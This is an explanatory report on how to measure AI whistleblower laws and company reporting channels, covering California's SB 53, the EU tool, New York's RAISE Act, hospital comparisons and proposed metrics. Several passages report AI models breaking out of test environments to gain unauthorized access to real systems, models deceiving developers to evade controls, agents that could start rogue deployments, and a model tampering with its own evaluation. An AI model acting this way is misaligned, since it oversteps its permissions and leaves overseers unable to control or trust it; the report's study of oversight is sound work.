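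The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has made the same kind of comparison for hospitals. Reviewers examined the records of 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018 and found 299 cases of harm. They then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these cases. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of the 266 cases with replies, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the other 16% had been captured, so the captured share was between 35% and 51%.

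The comparison below adds an earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, and the harm rates from HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients harmed in the hospital | 27% | about 25% |
| Share of harm events captured | 14% | 35–51% |
| What counted as captured | Incident reports | Incident reports and other surveillance |

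The record reviews didn't depend on staff reports, so they can show that harm remained common while hospitals captured more of it. But the increase from 14% may have little to do with staff becoming more willing to report. The later figure includes events that hospitals found by other means, most commonly reviews of medical records (54% of captured events) and real-time monitoring of patients (40%).

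For 46% of the events that hospitals missed, staff didn't consider what had happened to be harm. Some thought of it as a known side effect of treatment. Leaving those events out would raise the captured share to between 46% and 66%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* recommends a common definition of harm, which would make hospitals easier to compare. Without one, a hospital could improve its figures by defining harm more narrowly. Reviewing records also misses harm that nobody wrote down, so the true captured share is probably lower than these estimates.

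Hospitals don't always learn from the events they capture. The reviewers had enough information to follow what happened after 48 of the captured events. Hospitals investigated 17 of them and made changes after 11. They told outside authorities about only 5 of the 15 captured events they were required to report, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

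## What AI whistleblower laws and channels allow anyone to measure

Hospitals and airlines have collected safety reports for decades, along with other records to check them against, but AI companies have barely started. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which gives some of their employees whistleblower protections, and the European Union opened a reporting tool two months later. New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower protections, and a federal bill has not passed.

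Hardly any official numbers exist yet. California's first annual counts are due in 2027, and the page for the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* doesn't give the number of reports received. For now, an evaluator can only examine what the new channels will record and the few warnings that have become public in other ways.

### What California will count

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and some of its rules apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These employees may report a violation of the law's safety and transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic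 risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

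*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this threshold is too high for such uncertain risks. But employees can also report violations of the rules, and large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who sees the company skip a promised test can therefore report it without showing that 50 lives are in danger. These reports may be the easiest to check, because an investigator can compare the framework with what the company did.

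The law will produce four kinds of records.

| Record | Who receives it | What the state must report |
|---|---|---|
| Protected employees' reports to the Attorney General | The Attorney General, who may pass them to other officials | Anonymized yearly totals from 2027 |
| Reports through a large company's anonymous internal channel | The company, including its officers and directors every quarter | Nothing |
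| Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly totals from 2027 |
| Large companies' summaries of risks from models they use internally | The Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |

The yearly totals go to the legislature and the governor. Employees' reports, incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't request them.

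The internal channel could be the most informative of the four. A large company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and the actions the company has taken, so its files should show how long each investigation took and what changed afterwards. But the law doesn't require companies to publish even the number of reports.

The Attorney General's total will cover reports from only some of the people who might notice a problem. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, changes to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower protection still covers an engineer who reports a violation of the law but whose job doesn't include managing these risks. However,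 the Attorney General's total doesn't have to include that report.

The total will also be small, and it will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed. Suppose it rises from 6 in the first year to 12 in the second. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. The office might also have cleared a backlog, or one person might have sent seven of the 12 reports.

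The count of critical safety incidents may miss events that most people would consider serious. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as PBS reported. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. An incident can also qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's incidents probably don't qualify, since the company had mistakenly told its models that they were in a simulation. California could therefore report no critical incidents for a year in which models broke into several organizations' systems.

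### Europe, New York and Congress

The EU's tool is open to more people, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, to the Commission's AI Office. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Legal protection against retaliation was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), so people who reported in the tool's first eight months would not have had that protection.

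That delay would complicate a comparison over time. If reports increased after August, the new protection might have encouraged people to come forward, or more people might have heard of the tool. The European Commission also has a separate complaints tool for everyone else, which requires a name and contact details. The AI Office could compare the reports it gets through the two tools. If insiders send details that outsiders could not have known, their reports are more likely to reveal new cases than to strengthen existing ones. No one outside the office can make this comparison unless it publishes figures for each channel.

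New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original bill would have protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The law still requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It will therefore produce data on what companies disclose about themselves, with no matching data from their employees. (AI workers in New York may still have some protection, because Sayidali and colleagues single out the state's general whistleblower law as broader than most.)

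The two-list method can't reliably estimate hidden incidents from California's and New York's lists, because the same companies will report to both states. Nearly every incident on one list would also be on the other, so the formula would give an estimate of hidden incidents close to zero.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The bill would also cover failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists the bill as still in committee. In June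 2026 its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is to prohibit employers from discriminating against whistleblowers, so its data would mostly be retaliation complaints, like those in Call and colleagues' study. Such data leave out people who reported a danger and kept their jobs.

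### How AI safety reports differ from fraud reports

When a hospital bills for tests it never ran, the government can try to recover the money. An employee who warns that an AI model might help someone build a weapon may prevent enormous harm, but there is no money to recover. In Leder-Luis's formula for a single lawsuit, the amount recovered, R, is then zero, so the whistleblower's expected reward, πsR, is also zero. Anyone who stands to lose by reporting will need some other motive.

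In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. People with smaller savings or more to lose might well have signed.

The conduct that whistleblowers report may also be legal. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. If a program is measured by the share of reports that investigators "confirmed as violations", a correct warning about a legal danger would count as a failure. New laws could also change what counts as a violation. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were debating a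 bill that would make AI companies demonstrate reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). If it passed, some complaints about legal carelessness would become reports of violations, and the number of confirmed violations could rise even if the companies behaved as before.

Retaliation is also hard to measure because there are few companies and few insiders. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive's objections to a product launch. The company says the firing was for sexual discrimination against an employee, which the executive denies, and was unrelated to the objections. With thousands of similar employees, an evaluator could check whether people who raised concerns lost their jobs more often than people who didn't, but a single dismissal doesn't allow that comparison.

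AI systems also usually change before an investigation ends. Whistleblower suits over health care typically take more than two years. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* lists a major new model from Anthropic in June 2026, new releases from OpenAI and two competitors in July, and another OpenAI model in September. If incidents fall from one year to the next, an evaluator would need to know whether staff had become more willing to report problems early or the companies had replaced the models that caused them.

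Finally, experts disagree about the facts. It is much harder to establish whether a model is dangerous than whether a clinic performed a test, especially if the concern is about a future version. According to the Center for AI Safety, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models to be low-risk but personally estimated a more than 10% risk of human extinction within a decade. An investigator could agree with Hubinger about current models and still be unable to confirm the forecast.

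### Which designs work with a handful of companies

Most of the methods that economists use for fraud compare many firms. Those that compare records, reports or employees inside one firm do better.

| Design | Useful for AI companies? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries and awards | No | Usually no money to recover |
| Two-equation probit | No | Needs many firms and cases |
| Laws that reach some firms earlier | Hardly | Too few firms to compare |
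| Sudden extra scrutiny | Only for large numbers of incidents | A few incidents give a very wide range |
| Two lists of violations | Yes, inside one company | Needs audits independent of staff reports |
| Random audits | Yes, for fairly common problems | Companies keep huge numbers of records |
| Planted tests | Yes | Precision depends on the number of tests |
| Confidential surveys | Partly | Small teams make people easy to identify |
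| Scoring precursors | Not yet | No agreed model of AI accidents |

Suppose a new law covers three of six similar companies, and afterwards all three improve more than any of the others. Even this best possible result would occur by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. If even one of the other companies improved more than one of the three, the evidence would be weak. SB 53 doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't phase in its rules for some large developers before others.

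Anthropic's search for incidents in 2026 is a real example of sudden scrutiny inside one company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test, and found three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, they discovered that the first scan had left out some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases, but no others of similar or worse severity.

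If the big search found every incident, the first search caught three out of four, a detection rate of 75%. With only four cases, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 95%. The big search probably wasn't perfect either. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for a second review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude would not have reviewed an incident that left no such signs, and it may have overlooked some problems in its own behavior. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four separate failures.

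The incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first rate is closer to the risk in security tests where the model might reach the internet, and the second covers a huge mixture of mostly unrelated work. A company that wanted to look safe and its critics could each quote the rate that supports their case.

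Still, having these transcripts is a big advantage over investigating fraud, where the people responsible often destroy or falsify the evidence. Auditors could draw transcripts at random and check whether employees had reported the problems they contained. This would work best for fairly common problems. If an incident occurs once in 47,000 transcripts, auditors would need a random sample of about 140,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one such incident. They could reduce this number by sampling a larger share of the transcripts from risky tests and then weighting the results, as the IRS does with rich taxpayers.

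Planted tests suit the internal channels that SB 53 requires. Employees can report anonymously, so a tester wouldn't have to invent an identity, and the tester could check whether the monthly updates required by the law arrive. A company could run 20 agreed tests a year however few real reports it received.

Surveys are harder to do well with so few people. If a company divides its 200 employees who work on these risks into two groups for a list experiment, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, which makes the result almost useless. Asking all 200 directly would avoid that problem, but results for a team of six could easily reveal who had complained. An outside organization should therefore run the survey and publish only company-wide results.

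### The people who go public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned on social media that AI could end humanity. His post had more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compares it with a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first two days. According to Fortune, the posts differed mainly in reach and political timing, since the argument was not obviously new.

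By September, reporters had been speaking for months with dozens of AI company insiders who sounded increasingly worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Most of those people had not made their concerns public under their own names. Judged by press attention alone, concern inside the companies would seem to have surged in September. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Two prominent resignations so close together could mean that conditions had worsened, or that the attention Coxon received had made it easier to speak.

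Press attention also affects databases of AI problems. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which draws on news reports. If an equally worried researcher had resigned without press coverage, the monitor would probably have no entry for the resignation. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore partly measure what journalists find interesting.

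Money also affects who speaks. Coxon left two months before receiving any company shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said this removed any reason to inflate Anthropic's value. That is a fair answer to critics who say AI companies exaggerate dangers to raise their valuations, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct. By the selection formula, public accounts will overrepresent people who can afford to leave. Some of the best-informed employees may have the most to lose, so the public may not be hearing from them.

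SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but doesn't mention the press or social media. California's totals will therefore omit the warning in Coxon's post, the most widely read of the year, unless Coxon also reported it to the Attorney General.

### Companies' own reports and the examples they withhold

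Resignations overrepresent people who are alarmed, while companies' own documents are likely to understate the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR reviewed the unredacted version, so its staff could see how much the omissions mattered, which is rarely possible with a public source.

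Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because the safeguards were good. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

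This is one review of one company, and it doesn't show that Anthropic left out the examples to look better. A detailed account of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, which is another possible reason to leave them out. Whatever the motive, the public evidence in this case gave readers too favorable a picture.

Published reviews can be a selected sample too. Anthropic had the right to veto this one or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, since the review was critical. But the public might never learn about a review that a company vetoed, so several mild published reviews would be weak evidence of safety.

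METR had better terms for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and received extensive non-public data in addition to the full report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. An official with one employee's report will often be unable to classify it as true or false, since even evaluators with this much access could say only "plausible".

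SB 53 may eventually make it possible to measure how some redactions affect readers' judgments of risk. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish under the law, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. If the state obtained a random sample of the originals, independent reviewers could rate the risk after reading the public version of each document, then rate it again after reading the full version. The average change in their ratings would show whether the redactions had made the risk look larger or smaller, and by how much.

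## Metrics for AI safety reports about harm that has not happened

The state would learn more from AI companies' reporting channels if the companies measured how well those channels work, but there is little sign that they do. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave all nine AI companies it assessed zero out of ten for regularly measuring what happens to reports and to the people who make them. The institute gives a zero when it finds no information, so some companies may be doing this privately. Some of its scores for written policies also look unreliable. OpenAI scored zero on whether investigators can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, although its published policy describes a system for doing so.

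In its public appeal *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders in the industry, calls on companies to publish the outcomes of reports, how many reporters later left, how satisfied reporters were, and whether staff trust the system. It cites a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published some statistics about whistleblowing cases. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic has promised to monitor its channel for reporting violations of its safety framework, and once informally gave METR some information about how the channel was used.

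Some regulators already publish outcomes. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) covers all 1,252 whistleblower reports that the British financial regulator closed in the year to March 2026.

An AI company or regulator could start with the seven measures in the table. The set is only a proposal, but for each measure, the last column gives the closest thing anyone has tried.

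| Measure | Definition | Data source | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days from an employee's first awareness to a decision, and to the company's notice to an outside authority | Messages, logs and case files | OpenAI sets some deadlines but publishes no times |
| Well-founded reports | Share that independent reviewers find accurate and serious | Random sample of case files | The NRC publishes the share of nuclear allegations it confirms |
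| Verified change | Share followed by a change that an outsider has checked | Code, test results and procedures | The FCA publishes its actions, which is not quite the same |
| Retaliation | How often reporters leave or lose pay or duties within two years, compared with similar colleagues | Personnel records and interviews | The NRC counts complaints of discrimination |
| Planted tests | Share of test reports that the channel handles correctly | A sealed list of tests | Soltes tested hotlines at large American companies |
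| Overlap | Share of problems found by outside evaluators that staff had already reported | Evaluators' findings and the channel's records | HHS OIG did this for harm to hospital patients |
| Voice | Share of staff with a serious concern who told someone able to act | Confidential survey | AIWI has surveyed AI insiders but gives no rates |

### How long a company takes

Under its policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. The policy sets no deadlines for what it calls AI safety concerns, such as weak protection against misuse. But an intentional violation of the company's AI safety rules counts as misconduct, so how staff classify a report can determine whether it has a deadline. A company could avoid this problem by timing both kinds of report the same way.

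The easiest way to game a measure of response speed is to start the clock late. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained one security incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. That figure excludes any time before the company knew. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for unauthorized access in August 2026, it found a case from January. An auditor should therefore take the start date from messages and logs, not from the form that opens the case, and also record when the problem began.

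Leaving difficult cases open can also make a company look fast. Suppose it receives ten reports, decides six in ten days each, and is still considering the other four after 200 days. The average time for decided cases is ten days. Publishing the share of all reports decided within 30 days and within 200 days, which is 60% for both, would be more informative.

The time to outside notice should be measured until the company itself gives notice. If leaks counted as notice, a company could appear more open because its staff had given up on it. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

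### Whether the report was right and whether anything changed

A reviewer can treat a report as well-founded if its facts are substantially correct and a competent safety team, with the information available at the time, should have wanted to act or investigate further. This standard is better than asking only whether the company broke a rule, because many AI risks are still legal. A warning can meet it even if the harm never occurs.

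OpenAI's own reviews of safety concerns would not supply this measure, because a case file could show that senior managers had considered a concern without showing whether the employee was right. The reviews are meant to determine whether the right people are making a decision with enough information, and the company says they are not formal investigations. This is a reasonable approach, since experts often disagree about safety.

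Reviewers will also disagree about which reports are well founded. Suppose two reviewers each accept 30% of reports and agree with each other on 80%. If they had judged at random, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. A standard measure of agreement, called kappa, adjusts for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

They achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. A company that published the share of well-founded reports without this figure would make its reviewers' judgments look more reliable than they are.

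The share of reports that are well-founded could also rise because the company had discouraged people from reporting anything they weren't sure about. Critics of whistleblower programs worry about the opposite problem, too many weak reports. Suppose a new program raises the number of reports from 50 to 200 a year, while the well-founded share falls from 40% to 20%. The number of well-founded reports still doubles, from 20 to 40. If each report takes ten hours to review, the 150 extra reports take 1,500 hours, or 75 hours for each additional well-founded one. That would be little time to spend on finding a dangerous flaw in a model, but a lot for a minor lapse in paperwork. The greater danger is that a serious report waits behind a hundred weak ones, so a company should sort reports by severity when they arrive and publish the speed measure separately for the most severe.

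The British figures suggest that a flood isn't inevitable, though they depend on generous categories.

| What the FCA did with closed reports | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement | 59 | 5% |
| Action to reduce harm, such as visits and information requests | 464 | 37% |
| Used the report to inform its work | 662 | 53% |
| Recorded it only, as it did not indicate harm | 43 | 3% |
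| Other, such as duplicates | 24 | 2% |

The FCA could describe about 95% of these reports as useful, or 42% if it counted only direct action. But an information request counts as action even if nothing changes afterwards. For a change to count as verified, the company would have to name what it changed, and someone outside the responsible team would have to check it. A company could still game this by making trivial changes or by reversing them after the check. An unannounced second check a year later would catch reversals, and a severity score would give trivial changes little weight.

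### What happens to the people who report

The Future of Life Institute recommends watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation ends, and gave zero on this to all nine companies it rated. OpenAI says it may contact people who filed reports 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes in certain cases, such as harassment, but this would miss retaliation that starts later.

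A company can also disguise retaliation as a response to poor performance or as restructuring, or pay someone to leave quietly. The safeguard is to count every departure, demotion and pay cut among people who reported, whatever the official reason, and compare the rate with that of similar colleagues who didn't. An outside ombudsperson could hold the list of reporters so that managers never see it, although nobody can track those who never revealed who they were.

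Suppose 8 of 40 employees who filed safety reports (20%) leave within two years, compared with 12% of similar colleagues. The 95% interval for the reporters runs from about 10% to 35%, so the difference could be due to chance. Several companies would have to pool their figures to get a useful answer. Some reporters will also leave because they are disappointed with the company's decision. This isn't retaliation, but the company should still want to know about it.

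Counts of retaliation cases can't replace this comparison. AIWI repeats a claim that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. That figure doesn't measure the risk of retaliation for reporting internally, because it leaves out everyone who reported internally and did not suffer retaliation.

### Finding the concerns that never reach the channel

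A useful planted test for an AI company would contain a technical problem with a known answer, such as a transcript in which a model tampers with its own evaluation. The company passes only if its staff recognize the problem and send it to someone who can act. As in Soltes's study, the tests should resemble real reports, so that staff can't spot them and treat them differently.

Outside evaluators can identify problems independently of the reporting channel. In early 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR had access to the companies' most capable models and to non-public information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that such agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to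 stop. METR did not compare its findings with employees' reports, but a later assessment could.

Suppose evaluators find 12 serious problems at a company, and staff had already reported seven of them. The overlap is 58%, with a 95% interval of about 32–81%. The other five problems may be more informative than the percentage. If employees had noticed three of those and kept quiet, the company needs to make reporting safer, but if nobody had noticed any of the five, it needs better monitoring.

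A company could inflate the overlap by giving evaluators the staff's list of known problems, or by steering them towards systems staff had already examined. Evaluators should therefore choose where to look and submit their findings before they see any employee reports. METR's 2026 exercise was not designed to prevent this steering. Companies could leave at any point before approving the use of their information, without METR revealing it, and could redact non-public details.

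Only a survey can reach people who saw a problem and told nobody. The Future of Life Institute describes good practice as an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". This target is easy to hit if frightened people don't answer. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, 120 respond, and 84 agree. It could announce that it had reached 70%, but the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 42%, if all the nonrespondents disagree, to 82%, if they all agree. The company should publish that range.

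Questions about what people saw and whom they told are also better than questions about feelings. Even a careful survey can mislead. Anthropic cited a staff survey about the use of AI models in a risk report, but METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Employees must also trust whoever runs the survey. One person told AIWI that they felt uncomfortable even asking about their company's whistleblowing procedures.

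### Putting a number on harm that did not happen

Counting reports gives the same weight to a typing error in a safety document and a flaw that might help someone attack a power grid. A severity measure can correct this. The severity of a report is the yearly chance of the harm it warns about, multiplied by the size of that harm. If the company then fixes the problem,

**Expected harm avoided = (risk before − risk after) × size of harm**

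Suppose an employee reports that a safeguard against cyberattacks fails when users split a request into several harmless-looking parts. Reviewers estimate a 2% chance per year that someone will exploit this to cause $1 billion in damage. The report therefore has a severity of 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million a year. The company repairs the safeguard, and the estimated risk falls to 0.5%. Then

(0.02 − 0.005) × $1 billion = $15 million a year

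The remaining risk still carries an expected loss of $5 million a year. If the harm were 50 deaths instead of $1 billion in damage, the repair would prevent 0.75 expected deaths a year, and reviewers wouldn't have to assign a dollar value to a life.

As with a tip about fraud, the benefit of a safety report lasts only as long as the flaw would otherwise have remained. If another team would have found the flaw after six months, or the company would have replaced the model by then, the report prevented $7.5 million in expected harm.

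A tenfold disagreement between reviewers can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what they disagree about.

| Reviewer's view | Risk before | Risk after | Expected harm avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2% | 0.5% | $15 million |
| Both risks ten times lower | 0.2% | 0.05% | $1.5 million |
| Both risks ten times higher | 20% | 5% | $150 million |
| Only the remaining risk ten times lower | 2% | 0.05% | $19.5 million |

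In the last row, the reviewer thinks the repair worked far better than the original estimate implies, but the answer rises by only 30% because even a perfect repair can't remove more than the original 2%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on how dangerous the flaw was before the repair. They may also disagree about the size of the harm. If the second reviewer thought the damage would be $100 million instead of $1 billion, the answer would fall from $1.5 million to $150,000.

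The three reviewers' estimates are $1.5 million, $15 million and $150 million. Their average is $55.5 million, almost four times the middle estimate, and 90% of it comes from the most pessimistic reviewer's estimate. An evaluator who thinks all three reviewers are equally likely to be right should use the average, but should also publish the three estimates so that readers can see how much the average depends on one reviewer.

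A rough range can be enough for a decision, although critics can fairly call the figures falsely precise because AI reviewers have no agreed risk model like the nuclear industry's. If the repair costs $1 million a year, it is worth making under every row of the table. If it costs $5 million, the decision depends on whether the second reviewer is right, so the company knows which disagreement to investigate. Publishing "between $1 million and $150 million" avoids the misleading precision of "$15 million" alone and still shows that the report was not trivial.

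Labels such as "low" and "very low" avoid false precision, but readers can't tell from a single label whether a rating rose because the model became more dangerous or because the assessor became less confident. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models after incidents in cybersecurity tests, while adding that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change reflected greater uncertainty and may have been wise. Reporting a central estimate with a range would separate the level of risk from the assessor's uncertainty about it.

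When adding up the harm avoided across many reports, reviewers should first estimate the company's total yearly risk and make the individual reductions fit within it. If they credit ten reports with removing 1.5 percentage points of yearly risk each, the reductions add up to 15 points, which can't be right if they think the company's entire yearly risk was 5%.

### Who should set the probabilities

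The company's engineers know the system best, but the company benefits from a low estimate of how high the risk was before the report. The person who reported the problem may have become attached to a high estimate. Outside evaluators are better placed than either to judge the risk, although they often depend on the companies for access. METR says that it needs good working relationships with them, and that it has sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but that dependence is a good reason for a regulator or another independent body to choose and pay the reviewers.

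A panel of perhaps five reviewers could each write down an estimate before discussing it, so that the most senior person doesn't influence the others. They should also not know which version of the safeguard is the repaired one. If they receive both versions in random order, they can't give the company credit just for making an effort.

Nobody can check a 2% chance of catastrophe by waiting, but reviewers can also forecast events that will soon have an answer. For example, will outside testers get past the repaired safeguard within a week? The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is

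(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If the testers succeed, a reviewer who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who said 20% scores 0.64. After a few dozen questions, an official could give more weight to the reviewers with the best average scores.

Testing whether reviewers can tell a 2% risk from a 0.2% risk requires many questions about unlikely events, such as whether a particular safeguard will fail in the next month. Good forecasts of likely events don't show this ability. Over 150 such questions, a reviewer who always says 2% expects three failures, and one who always says 0.2% expects 0.3. If three safeguards fail, the second reviewer is almost certainly too optimistic. A single company may not have 150 comparable safeguards, so reviewers would probably need questions from several companies.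 The scores can identify bad forecasters, but a reviewer who predicts ordinary failures well could still be wrong about a catastrophe with no precedent.

### Building a program that researchers can evaluate

A new program is much easier to judge if its designers plan the evaluation before launch. The steps below are proposals for AI companies and regulators, but each uses known methods from other fields.

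The designers should survey the concerns employees have seen and voiced before the launch, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline afterward. They could then introduce the program to some teams before others. AI companies can't delay protections that the law already requires, and shouldn't delay basic ones even where it doesn't, but they can stagger extra features, such as an outside ombudsperson or better training. Suppose a company randomly picks six of its 12 teams to start in January and the rest start in July. If the program had no effect, all six early teams would improve more than every late team only one time in 924. With six whole companies, three early and three late, the equivalent result would occur one time in 20.

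The company would need about 170 witnesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of witnesses who speak up. If a fifth of staff see a serious problem each year, each group would need about 850 employees, and somewhat more because people on the same team tend to give similar answers. Smaller companies would have to run the experiment together. Staff on teams that get the new features later may also hear about them from friends and become more willing to speak up, which would make the program look weaker than it is.

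Definitions should stay fixed. The FCA refined its categories of allegation in January 2026, so it had to present its most common allegations for two separate periods of the same year. If a definition has to change, staff can classify a sample of old cases under both versions to see how much of any later change comes from the new wording. Emphasizing one category causes a similar problem. In one quarter, the FCA took significant action in 56 cases, seven times as many as a year earlier. But Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* reports that the share of closed cases with any direct action fell slightly, from 44.3% to 43.0%.

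Outcomes should also be grouped by the year the report was received, not the year the case was closed. In 2025/26, the FCA received 22% more reports than in the previous year, when it had been clearing a backlog, but closed 511 fewer cases.

As with tips to an agency, the person handling a new report should record what the company already knew and how likely it was to find the problem anyway. The company would seal this record in a case file, compute a digital fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents), and deposit the code with a regulator. Five years later, researchers could open the file under a confidentiality agreement and use the code to confirm that nobody had rewritten it after learning how the case ended. Later notes would go into separate files with their own fingerprints.

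Case files are more sensitive than the unredacted risk reports that Anthropic has shared with METR because they involve employees who may still work at the company, so researchers would need to see them with names removed. Companies must also keep the files long enough for researchers to study them. The Future of Life Institute found no clear policy at any of the nine companies on how long they keep records of reports and investigations.

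Publishing results is hardest when few people report. Suppose a company announces nine reports, four about security and three about deceptive models, and withholds the number in the only other category, biological weapons, to protect the people involved. Anyone can subtract to find there were two, and a manager on a small team could probably guess who made them. The company should combine categories until each has at least about five reports, or publish totals for several years together. A regulator could also publish one total for the whole industry. These totals are less detailed, but annual figures based on two or three reports would mean little anyway.

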